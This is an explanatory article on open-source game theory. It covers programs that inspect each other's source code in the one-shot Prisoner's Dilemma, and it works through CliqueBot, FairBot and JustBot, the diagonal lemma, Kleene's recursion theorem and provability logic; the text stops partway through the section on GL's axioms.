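# Fixed-Point Constructions for Programs That Inspect Their Opponent's Source Code

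## Programs that read each other's code, and what they can prove

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its standard example, this makes mutual cooperation possible between players who meet only once. Some programs achieve cooperation by searching for mathematical proofs about their opponents. Such a program tries to prove a statement about how its opponent acts towards it, so the program has to refer to itself. Fixed-point theorems in logic show how to write sentences and programs that refer to themselves.

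### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 as part of the Rand Corporation's work on game theory, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Two players each choose once to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

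| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the four payoffs matters. A player does best by defecting against a cooperator (3), followed by mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (1), and cooperating against a defector (0). Each player earns one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone), although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

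In the Prisoner's Dilemma with source-code exchange, player 1 submits a program A and player 2 a program B. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the payoffs still come from the table. Howard credits the idea to the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. The rules must exclude programs that run forever. Howard imposes a time limit, while Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts.

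The argument for defection does not apply to this game because it compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. Here, each program reads the other's code, so a player who changes programs may also change what the other program returns. Tennenholtz calls a pair of submitted programs a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one.

### CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot

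CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, whatever their input. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs exchange source code, and the equilibria of interest are the new ones that the exchange makes possible.

CliqueBot supplies the simplest of these. It cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

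```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = CliqueBot's code: return C
    else: return D
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the comparison fails, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who deviated earns 0 or 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This holds whatever the new program does, because CliqueBot compares only the text. Tennenholtz extended the argument to other games, showing that every feasible combination of payoffs can be achieved in some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could limit that player to.

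Howard had described the same program sixteen years earlier under the name MIRROR, and compared it with unconditional defection in an imaginary tournament. Five MIRROR programs and five defectors each play every other entrant once. All nine of a defector's opponents defect against it, so it scores 9 points. A MIRROR program scores 2 points against each of the four other MIRROR programs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. As his paper went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the result in an unpublished 1984 article. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

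CliqueBot also never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate too. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls an agent X *unexploitable* if no agent Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable, while CooperateBot is exploitable.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. If one player adds a comment to the code, or a few spaces, as Howard noted, the two programs still follow the same rule but are no longer exact copies, so both defect and each player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by submitting the other's exact text, but the players submit simultaneously and cannot correct the mismatch afterwards. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that translating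 one program into another programming language has the same effect.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of acceptable programs, but object that somebody then has to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program. A player would rather base its move on what the opponent does than on how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way to find out what the opponent does is to run its program. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer.

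A proof can avoid this, because one can often prove what a program returns without running it, just as one can prove that a sum is even without adding it up. A program can use such proofs only if they are objects it can search for and check.

### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also express statements about programs and proofs, using Gödel's method of encoding them as numbers. A formula is a finite string of symbols, a proof is a finite list of formulas, and a program is a finite text, so each can be assigned a number, called its Gödel number. A mechanical check can determine whether a given number encodes a valid proof of a given formula, and PA can express that check as an arithmetical relation between the proof's number and the formula's number,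 called the proof predicate.

For a sentence φ, □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that encodes a PA proof of φ". PA ⊢ φ also means that PA proves φ, but Levine stresses the difference between the two. PA ⊢ φ is an assertion that a mathematician makes about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence inside PA that may itself occur in a proof. □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ holds, but whether PA can prove □φ or its negation is a separate question.

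The box satisfies three derivability conditions in PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry, Löb formulated them as a simpler replacement for conditions that Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939.

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. When PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that a proof of it exists. Someone holds a particular proof, and PA can verify that particular number.
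2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that from a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ one obtains a proof of ψ. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves that whenever a proof of φ exists, so does a proof of that fact. This is condition 1 carried out inside PA.

A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction (written ⊥), such as 0 = 1. It is *sound* if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction is false. Everything here assumes that PA is sound.

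The consistency of PA can be written as the arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥, which means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. It follows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. For example, adding the axiom □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction, makes the theory unsound because the axiom is false. But the theory is still consistent, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥.

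Adding the true sentence ¬□⊥ to PA instead gives a stronger theory, PA+1. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the extra axiom that PA+n is consistent. Each theory after PA proves the consistency of the one before it, but none proves its own. If PA is sound, they all are. An unmarked □ always refers to proofs in PA, even when it appears in a proof in PA+1.

Condition 1 starts from a *proof* of φ, so it is a mistake to read it as the implication φ → □φ ("if φ is true, φ is provable"). The incompleteness theorem shows that this implication is false for the sentence ¬□⊥, since PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

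### Agents as formulas

Barasz and colleagues use the coding to replace programs with formulas. An agent is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable, a blank that can be filled with a number. If X and Y are agents, filling the blank in X with the Gödel number of Y produces a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. CooperateBot can be the formula "y = y", which is true of every number, and DefectBot can be "y ≠ y", which is true of none. For readability, [X(Y) = C] denotes the sentence X(Y), and [X(Y) = D] denotes its negation.

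Representing agents as formulas has two advantages. First, there is no program that could run forever. Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, so each agent has a definite action against every other. Second, formulas avoid the delicate estimates of proof length needed to prove things about real programs that search for proofs about each other.

An agent may have a definite action that nobody can derive. For example, Barasz and colleagues mention formulas for which X(Y) is undecidable in every PA+n. They set such cases aside because the agents they care about have versions that limit the proof search and always return an answer.

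### True, provable, unprovable, provably unprovable

Most errors in this subject come from treating two statements as equivalent when they differ by one step of provability. DefectBot, which always defects, is enough to show that they are not equivalent. Let X be any agent, and let δ be the sentence [DefectBot(X) = C], "DefectBot cooperates with X".

| Statement | In symbols | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
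| δ is true | δ | No, DefectBot defects |
| δ is provable | PA ⊢ δ | No, PA proves only truths |
| δ is not provable | ¬□δ | Yes |
| "δ is not provable" is provable in PA | PA ⊢ ¬□δ | No |
| "δ is not provable" is provable in PA+1 | PA+1 ⊢ ¬□δ | Yes |

The last two rows are the surprising ones. PA proves that DefectBot defects, and it is tempting to conclude that PA also proves that no proof of the opposite exists. Barasz and colleagues state that it does not, and the derivability conditions show why:

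1. PA ⊢ ¬δ, since "y ≠ y" fails for every number. In other words, PA ⊢ δ → ⊥.
2. By condition 1, PA ⊢ □(δ → ⊥).
3. By condition 2, PA ⊢ □δ → □⊥. If PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.
4. Turned round, PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□δ. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so PA+1 ⊢ ¬□δ.
5. A contradiction implies everything, so PA ⊢ ⊥ → δ, and conditions 1 and 2 give PA ⊢ □⊥ → □δ. A PA proof of ¬□δ would therefore yield a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which the second incompleteness theorem excludes.

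Inside PA, then, "PA never proves that DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". The first statement, ¬□δ, is true, but PA does not prove it, so truth and provability, the first two notions in the table, are different, although they agree for δ itself.

The gap affects agents. Suppose an agent Z cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PA has no such proof for DefectBot, so Z defects. A second agent that searches for a proof that Z defects against DefectBot will find one in PA+1 but not in PA, because the proof has to establish that Z's search fails.

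### The circular definition

The rule that Z follows is the natural replacement for CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues call the agent FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(FairBot) = C]: return C
    else: return D
```

Some papers, including *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), use the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", for a version of FairBot that limits the length of the proofs it searches. FairBot's choice does not depend on comments, spacing or programming language as such. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and what PA proves is true.

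However, this is not yet a definition, because the name FairBot occurs in its own second line. Written as a formula with a blank for the opponent, FairBot would have to contain the sentence that results from putting FairBot's Gödel number into the opponent's formula. That number depends on every symbol of FairBot's formula, so one cannot compute it before completing the formula that requires it. CliqueBot has the same problem where its code mentions "CliqueBot's code".

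## Writing a program that refers to its own code

No text can contain a complete copy of itself together with anything else, since the copy would have to be shorter than the original. But a text can contain a description from which a reader can rebuild it. English allows this through quotation marks:

> "contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation" contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation.

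The sentence describes the result of writing a certain nine-word phrase after its own quotation. That result is the sentence itself, which has eighteen words, so the sentence is true. It never uses the words "this sentence", and one can write the phrase before the full sentence exists. Formulas and programs can refer to themselves in the same way, with Gödel numbers in place of quotation marks.

### The diagonal lemma

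The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

Here ⌜D⌝ is the Gödel number of D. Inside a formula, ⌜D⌝ and other names of numbers stand for numerals, the strings of symbols that denote those numbers, because a formula cannot contain a number itself.

The proof needs a function that substitutes a number into a formula. If u is the Gödel number of a formula with one free variable, let sub(u, n) be the Gödel number of the sentence that results from replacing the variable with the numeral for n. Computing sub is mechanical, so PA has a formula S(u, n, v) that is true exactly when v = sub(u, n). For any particular u and n, PA can also prove what the result is and that there is only one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, n can be u itself. Computing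 sub(u, u) corresponds to writing a phrase after its own quotation.

The proof then takes five steps:

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (S(x, x, y) ∧ F(y)). In words: "putting the numeral for x into formula number x gives a sentence whose number has property F".
2. B(x) is a complete formula, so it has a Gödel number. Call it k.
3. Put the numeral for k into B(x), and let D be the resulting sentence B(k), which is ∃y (S(k, k, y) ∧ F(y)).
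4. Compute sub(k, k). Formula number k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝, and PA can verify this: PA ⊢ ∀y (S(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝).
5. Use step 4 to replace S(k, k, y) in D with y = ⌜D⌝. This gives PA ⊢ D ↔ ∃y (y = ⌜D⌝ ∧ F(y)), and therefore PA ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The proof avoids circularity by defining F first, then B, then the number k, and finally D. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) makes the same point about its own version of the proof, which never uses a sentence before constructing it. The lemma adds no axiom to PA and only exhibits a theorem that PA already had, so this kind of self-reference cannot make PA inconsistent.

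For example, let F(x) mean "PA does not prove sentence number x". The lemma then gives a sentence D that is true exactly when PA does not prove it. If PA proved D, D would be false, which is impossible if PA is sound. So PA does not prove D, and D is true. The proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses this sentence.

Many readers can check each step and still not see why the proof works. *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* quotes a logician who knows nobody with a fully satisfying understanding of it, and suggests deriving the lemma from a puzzle about adjectives. An adjective is heterological if it does not describe itself. "Long" is heterological because it is a short word, while "short" is not. The paradox comes from asking whether "heterological" is heterological. In the proof, applying a formula to its own number corresponds to asking whether an adjective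 describes itself. If F meant "is not true", B would be the formula for "heterological", and D, which applies B to its own number, would be the paradoxical sentence. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because, as Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers of true sentences, although there is a formula that is true of exactly the numbers of provable sentences.

### A sentence, its number and its equivalents

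The lemma is often misread as D ↔ F(D), but F is a formula about numbers, so F(D) is not well-formed. The distinction matters because a sentence equivalent to its own negation would be a contradiction, while a sentence equivalent to a claim about its own code number need not be. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) calls the second kind of solution an intensional fixed point and shows that the diagonal lemma is its arithmetic case.

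PA proves that D and F(⌜D⌝) are equivalent, but they are different sentences. In the usual coding schemes they must differ, because the Gödel number of a string is larger than any number whose numeral occurs in the string. A sentence therefore cannot contain the numeral of its own Gödel number, although it can contain a calculation that produces that number.

For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. If PA proves that two sentences are equivalent, then a proof of either yields a proof of the other, so □ holds for both or for neither. But a formula that inspects the text of a sentence may distinguish them. For example, "Sentence number x begins with ∃" can be true of D and false of F(⌜D⌝). An opponent that reads source code can respond to the same kind of difference.

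### One formula for every opponent

An agent is a formula with a blank for the opponent, while the diagonal lemma produces a sentence with no blank. One could apply the lemma separately for each opponent, but this would give a different sentence every time and no single agent to submit. Critch (2016) therefore uses a version with a parameter, the Parametric Diagonal Lemma. For every formula G(n, x) with two free variables there is a formula ψ(x) such that

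PA ⊢ ∀x (ψ(x) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, x)).

The number ⌜ψ⌝ encodes the formula with its blank still open, so it does not depend on x. The proof changes only the function that fills in blanks. Let sub₁(u, n) be the Gödel number of the formula obtained by putting the numeral for n into the first blank of the formula with Gödel number u and leaving the second blank open. Let S₁(u, n, v) express v = sub₁(u, n) in PA.

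1. Let B(z, x) be ∃y (S₁(z, z, y) ∧ G(y, x)), and let k be its Gödel number.
2. Let ψ(x) be B(k, x). Its first blank now contains k and its second blank is open.
3. By definition, sub₁(k, k) is the Gödel number of B(k, x), which is ψ(x). PA verifies this: PA ⊢ ∀y (S₁(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜ψ⌝).
4. This equivalence does not involve x, so one can use it inside ψ(x) for all x at once. The result is PA ⊢ ∀x (ψ(x) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, x)).

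To define an agent, we write G as though the agent's own number were an ordinary input, n. For CliqueBot, the simplest case, G(n, x) is "x = n". By the lemma, there is a formula CliqueBot(x) that PA proves equivalent to x = ⌜CliqueBot⌝, so CliqueBot cooperates exactly when the opponent's number is its own.

### Deriving FairBot's formula

Let x be the opponent's Gödel number and n FairBot's own. The opponent cooperates with FairBot if the opponent's formula becomes true when its blank contains n. FairBot needs a proof of this, so the condition on which it acts is

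G(n, x): "the formula whose number is x, with the numeral for n in its blank, has a PA proof".

In symbols this is ∃v (S(x, n, v) ∧ Prov(v)), where Prov(v) means that some number encodes a PA proof of sentence number v. The order of x and n in S(x, n, v) matters because exchanging them gives an agent that looks for a proof of its own cooperation instead of the opponent's.

The parametric lemma turns G into an agent FB, short for FairBot:

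PA ⊢ ∀x (FB(x) ↔ G(⌜FB⌝, x)).

Now take a particular opponent Y and put its number in for x. The left side becomes FB(⌜Y⌝), which is the sentence [FB(Y) = C]. On the right side, PA computes sub(⌜Y⌝, ⌜FB⌝) and finds the Gödel number of the sentence [Y(FB) = C]. The whole line becomes

PA ⊢ [FB(Y) = C] ↔ □[Y(FB) = C].

Barasz and colleagues use this equivalence as FairBot's definition, and proofs about FairBot's matches need nothing else about how its formula is written.

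The construction had to supply a name only for FairBot itself. FairBot's formula does not mention Y, because it receives Y's number as the input x. This is still true when two FairBots play each other. In that case x is ⌜FB⌝, and the equivalence becomes [FB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(FB) = C]. The equivalence alone does not state which move FairBot makes against itself, and the lemma does not settle whether a different formula could satisfy the same equivalence and act differently.

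### The recursion theorem

Programs can refer to themselves by the same method. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, concerns any program f that takes two inputs. It states that there is a program e that takes one input and satisfies, for every x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

On the left, e runs on x, and on the right, f receives the text of e as data. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) states that every procedure "might as well use its own source code". A programmer writes f with an extra input for the program's own text, and the theorem turns f into a program that doesn't need that input.

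The proof uses a function bind(p, a), which takes a two-input program p and returns the text of a one-input program that runs p with a as its first input. Let q be the following program:

```
q(y, x):
    compute the text bind(y, y)
    return f(bind(y, y), x)
```

Let e be bind(q, q). Running e on x runs q with its own text as the first input and x as the second. So q computes bind(q, q), which is e, and returns f(e, x). *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) gives a proof that uses the same self-application and whose steps match those of the parametric lemma.

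| Step | Formulas | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the first blank | sub₁(u, n) | bind(p, a) |
| Write something that applies its input to itself | B(z, x) | q(y, x) |
| Apply it to itself | ψ(x) is B(k, x) | e is bind(q, q) |
| Result | PA proves ψ(x) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, x) | e(x) = f(e, x) |

A program that prints its own source code is called a quine. The Python program below uses the same trick to obtain its own text, but passes the text to a function instead of printing it.

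```python
import sys
t = 'import sys\nt = %r\nme = t %% t\ndef act(me, opponent):\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"\nprint(act(me, sys.stdin.read()))\n'
me = t % t
def act(me, opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
print(act(me, sys.stdin.read()))
```

The string `t` is a template for the whole program, with a blank, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The third line fills the blank with a quoted copy of `t` and turns the double percent sign into a single one. The variable `me` then holds the program's exact text, including the final line break, although the program never opens its own file. The last line reads the opponent's source code and prints a move.

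With this `act`, the program is CliqueBot. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists nearly the same program, which prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise, among the applications of Kleene's theorem. Replacing the body of `act` with a search for a proof that `opponent` prints C when it reads `me` would give FairBot. The template also contains the text of `act`, so it needs the same change. If a programmer edits only the working copy, the program still runs, but `me` holds the text of a different program.

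*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) proves a second common form of the recursion theorem. For every computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves the same before and after the transformation. For example, if the transformation adds 1 to a program's number, it changes every program, yet for some e, programs number e and e + 1 give the same output on every input. As with the diagonal lemma, the two sides are equivalent but need not be identical as texts.

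### Self-reference and halting

The recursion theorem does not guarantee that the program it supplies will halt, because the equation e(x) = f(e, x) also holds when both sides run forever. For example, f might run e on x, wait for the answer and return the opposite move. No program that halts can satisfy the equation for this f, since if it returned C it would have to return D, and vice versa. The program e that the theorem supplies therefore never returns anything.

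Less contrived programs have the same problem. A program with access to its own text can call itself by running that text in an interpreter. This is how the theorem makes recursive definitions possible, and it is where the theorem gets its name. A recursive definition that never reaches a base case runs forever, and so do two agents that simulate each other.

When FairBot is defined as a formula, it defects whenever there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A program that searches through all proofs in order returns C if it finds such a proof, but if none exists, as with DefectBot, it searches forever and never reaches the line `return D`. The pseudocode "if PA proves ..., else ..." obscures this problem because it relies on a test that no program can carry out for every sentence.

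If f halts on all inputs, then e does too, because it only builds its own text and runs f. For example, an agent that checks finitely many proofs and then defects still halts after the construction gives it access to its own code.

### Two programs that name each other

In an ordinary match, each program receives the other's code as input, so neither has to refer to the other in advance. But if two players agree beforehand to submit different programs, A and B, and want each to cooperate only with A and B, each program must contain or compute the other's text.

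Programs A and B cannot each contain the other's current text if it is simply pasted in. Pasting A's text into B changes B, so the copy of B inside A is out of date. Correcting that copy changes A, which makes the copy of A inside B out of date, and the corrections never end. Imamura encountered the same problem in computer security, where two servers must each check a fingerprint of the other's software before exchanging confidential data. Writing one server's fingerprint into the other's software changes the other's fingerprint.

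The double recursion theorem solves this. Imamura credits Raymond Smullyan with the general version, for any finite number of programs. For two programs it states that, given any specifications f₁ and f₂, there are programs A and B such that for every x

A(x) = f₁(A, B, x) and B(x) = f₂(A, B, x).

The proof reduces the pair to a single program with a switch. Suppose a program e takes an input x and a switch set to 1 or 2. Let A be e with the switch fixed at 1, and B be e with the switch fixed at 2. By the ordinary recursion theorem, e can use its own text to compute the texts of A and B. It then runs f₁ on A, B and x if the switch is 1, and f₂ on the same inputs if the switch is 2, so A and B meet their specifications.

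Imamura built PyReflect, a tool that does this for Python. Every program it produces contains the same block of data, which holds templates for all the programs in the group. Each program also contains a label for its own role and the code for that role. A short function can rebuild the exact text of any program in the group from the block.

If f₁ and f₂ both specify "cooperate if the opponent's text is A or B, and otherwise defect", then A and B cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves. The pair is a program equilibrium for the same reason as a pair of CliqueBots, and it is just as fragile. In PyReflect's current form, every program in the group carries the shared data, so changing one means regenerating them all.

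Imamura also identifies when double recursion is unnecessary. A fixed point is required only when programs need each other's text in a loop, including when a program needs its own text. Otherwise, one can write each program after the ones whose text it needs and paste in their finished texts.

### JustBot

Barasz and colleagues describe an agent whose definition looks almost the same as FairBot's:

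```
JustBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(FairBot) = C]: return C
    else: return D
```

FairBot's definition is circular because it refers to FairBot's own text. JustBot's definition refers to FairBot's text but not to its own, so one can write FairBot first and paste its number into JustBot. In the notation used to derive FairBot, JustBot is the formula G(⌜FB⌝, x), where ⌜FB⌝ is a fixed numeral. Defining JustBot requires no application of the diagonal lemma beyond the one that produced FairBot.

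The parametric lemma gave PA ⊢ ∀x (FB(x) ↔ G(⌜FB⌝, x)). The right side is JustBot's formula, so PA proves that FairBot and JustBot make the same move against every opponent. Their Gödel numbers still differ, because JustBot's formula contains the numeral for FairBot's Gödel number and so must have a larger Gödel number.

An opponent can exploit that difference. Let E be the agent "x = ⌜FB⌝", which cooperates only with this FairBot and defects against everything else. PA proves that E cooperates with FairBot, since this only requires proving that a number equals itself. FairBot and JustBot both find the proof and cooperate with E. E cooperates with FairBot but defects against JustBot, because JustBot's number is not ⌜FB⌝.

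| Match | First agent's move | E's move | Payoffs (first agent, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against E | C | C | 2, 2 |
| JustBot against E | C | D | 0, 3 |

FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot is not, even though they make the same move against any given opponent. Both cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. That proof protects FairBot, but it protects JustBot only if the opponent treats JustBot the same way.

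An opponent Z cannot exploit JustBot if Z's move depends only on what PA can prove about how other agents act. Barasz and colleagues show that such a Z cannot distinguish two agents that PA proves to act alike. If JustBot cooperates with Z, then PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. Since PA is sound, Z does cooperate with FairBot, and hence also with JustBot. E can exploit JustBot because it looks at the code in some other way.

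A programmer can easily write a JustBot by accident. Suppose `act` in the Python program above contains a proof search, and the programmer adds a comment to the file but not to the template. The program then searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with the version without the comment. An opponent that cooperates only with that version will exploit the new one, even though the comment does not change how the program plays. An agent gets FairBot's guarantee only if the text it reasons about is the text the player submits.

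### The length of an agent's name

In PA, the standard numeral for n is 0 preceded by n copies of the successor symbol S, so 3 is written SSS0. This unary notation makes the numerals for Gödel numbers extremely long. If a coding scheme uses eight binary digits per character, the Gödel number of a 1,000-character formula has up to 8,000 binary digits. It can be nearly 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸, and its numeral would contain about that many symbols.

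The construction increases the length further because it encodes twice. FairBot's formula contains the numeral for k, the number of the formula B. If B has 1,000 characters and the numeral is unary, FairBot's formula has around 10²⁴⁰⁸ symbols. FairBot's own number, ⌜FB⌝, is exponentially larger still, and any proof that writes it in unary must contain a numeral of that length.

The length of an agent's name does not matter if the agent can search through all proofs, because it can find a proof of any length. If it checks only proofs up to some length, it may miss one just because its own name does not fit.

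Binary notation solves the problem. PA can build a number from its binary digits by repeatedly doubling and adding 1 where the digit is 1, so 6 is 2 × (2 × 1 + 1). Each digit takes a fixed number of symbols, so the length of the numeral for n is proportional to the logarithm of n. Critch uses numerals of this kind for agents with a limited search. A formula with 1,000 characters then has a numeral of several thousand digits, which is only a constant factor longer than the formula. FairBot's formula stays a manageable length even with the numeral for k inside it, and so does the numeral for FairBot.

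## Checking that the definition settles one action

The fixed-point constructions guarantee that an agent with a circular definition exists, but not that the definition determines what the agent does. For example, the equivalence for FairBot's match against itself left FairBot's move open.

We can read such a definition as an equation in which the agent's move is the unknown. The equation may have no solution, one, or several, depending on whether the agent's rule refers to the opponent's actual move, a simulation of the opponent, or a proof about the opponent.

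### Conditioning on the opponent's actual move

Let p mean "Row's program cooperates" and q mean "Column's program cooperates". If each program cooperates exactly when the other does, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ p. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them. If Column's program instead cooperates exactly when Row's defects, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p. Together they imply p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution.

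Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge developed a formal theory of programs like these. Each program is a decision tree whose branches have conditions on the players' past, present or future moves. An outcome is *coherent* if every move in it satisfies the condition attached to that move. Their examples for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cover every possible number of coherent outcomes. In the table, CD means that Row cooperates and Column defects.

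| Row cooperates exactly when | Column cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects | (any condition) | none |
| always | Row cooperates | CC |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | CC, DD |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | CC, DC, DD |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | CC, CD, DC, DD |

They also try the rule "cooperate exactly when my cooperating implies that you cooperate", and say that CC and DD are both still coherent if both players use it. This seems to be a slip, because only CC is coherent. If Row defects, "if Row cooperates, then Column cooperates" is true because its first half is false, so the rule requires Row to cooperate, which rules out DD.

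If no decision depends on itself through a circle of conditions, there is provably exactly one coherent outcome. This covers strategies for the repeated game such as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With circular conditions, even deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method.

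The three authors do not count a missing or ambiguous outcome against their theory, since a game can also have no Nash equilibrium or several. That reply is fair if the aim is to identify the outcomes consistent with the players' rules. But a submitted program has to return a move, and Barasz and colleagues object that a rule with no fixed point, or several, does not correspond to an algorithm.

### Conditioning on a simulation

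Two programs that simulate each other and copy the result never return a move, even though their equations, p ↔ q and q ↔ p, have two solutions.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a small probability ε of cooperating outright. The program is called the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
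```

Suppose two copies meet, and each run draws its own random number. The run that determines Row's move stops immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates Column's program, which also stops with probability ε or else simulates Row's program, and so on. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε. To find the expected number N, note that with probability 1 − ε there is one simulation, plus however many that simulation goes on to start:

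N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), so N = (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.1 this is 9 simulations for each player's move, and for ε = 0.01 it is 99. The process ends with probability 1. The innermost run returns C and every run outside it passes C on, so both players cooperate.

The same result follows from equations for probabilities. Let p and q now be the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate. Then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and for any ε above 0 the only solution is p = q = 1. If ε is 0, the equations reduce to p = q, so any probability is a solution. The repair also works when Column simulates Row and returns the opposite move. Then q = 1 − p, so p = 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half. Without the repair, the corresponding equation p ↔ ¬p had no solution.

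The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it can now be exploited. With this game's payoffs, DefectBot earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε.

| ε | Expected nested simulations | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |

Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, so two copies form a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as 2/3 because, in its version of the game, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. The note also proves that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

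Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each nested simulation corresponding to an earlier round. The comparison fails with three players. A program that must simulate both of the others starts two new runs with probability 1 − ε. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that each run then starts 2 − 2ε others on average. If ε is below 1/2, the average exceeds 1 and the number of runs may grow without limit. For ε = 0.1, the process stops with probability only 1/9.

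One of their solutions gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes a maximum depth T in advance. Every simulation receives a shortened copy of the sequence, so no chain of simulations can be longer than T. They also note that simulation has an advantage over proof, because a program can run a large neural network even when it can prove nothing useful about the network.

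### Provability logic

FairBot's condition concerns the existence of a proof, so its equation contains a box. Solving equations of this kind requires only the general laws that the box obeys, and the logic GL (for Gödel and Löb) collects them. Its formulas consist of variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these axioms:

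- every formula that has the form of a propositional tautology;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A.

GL has two rules. B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A.

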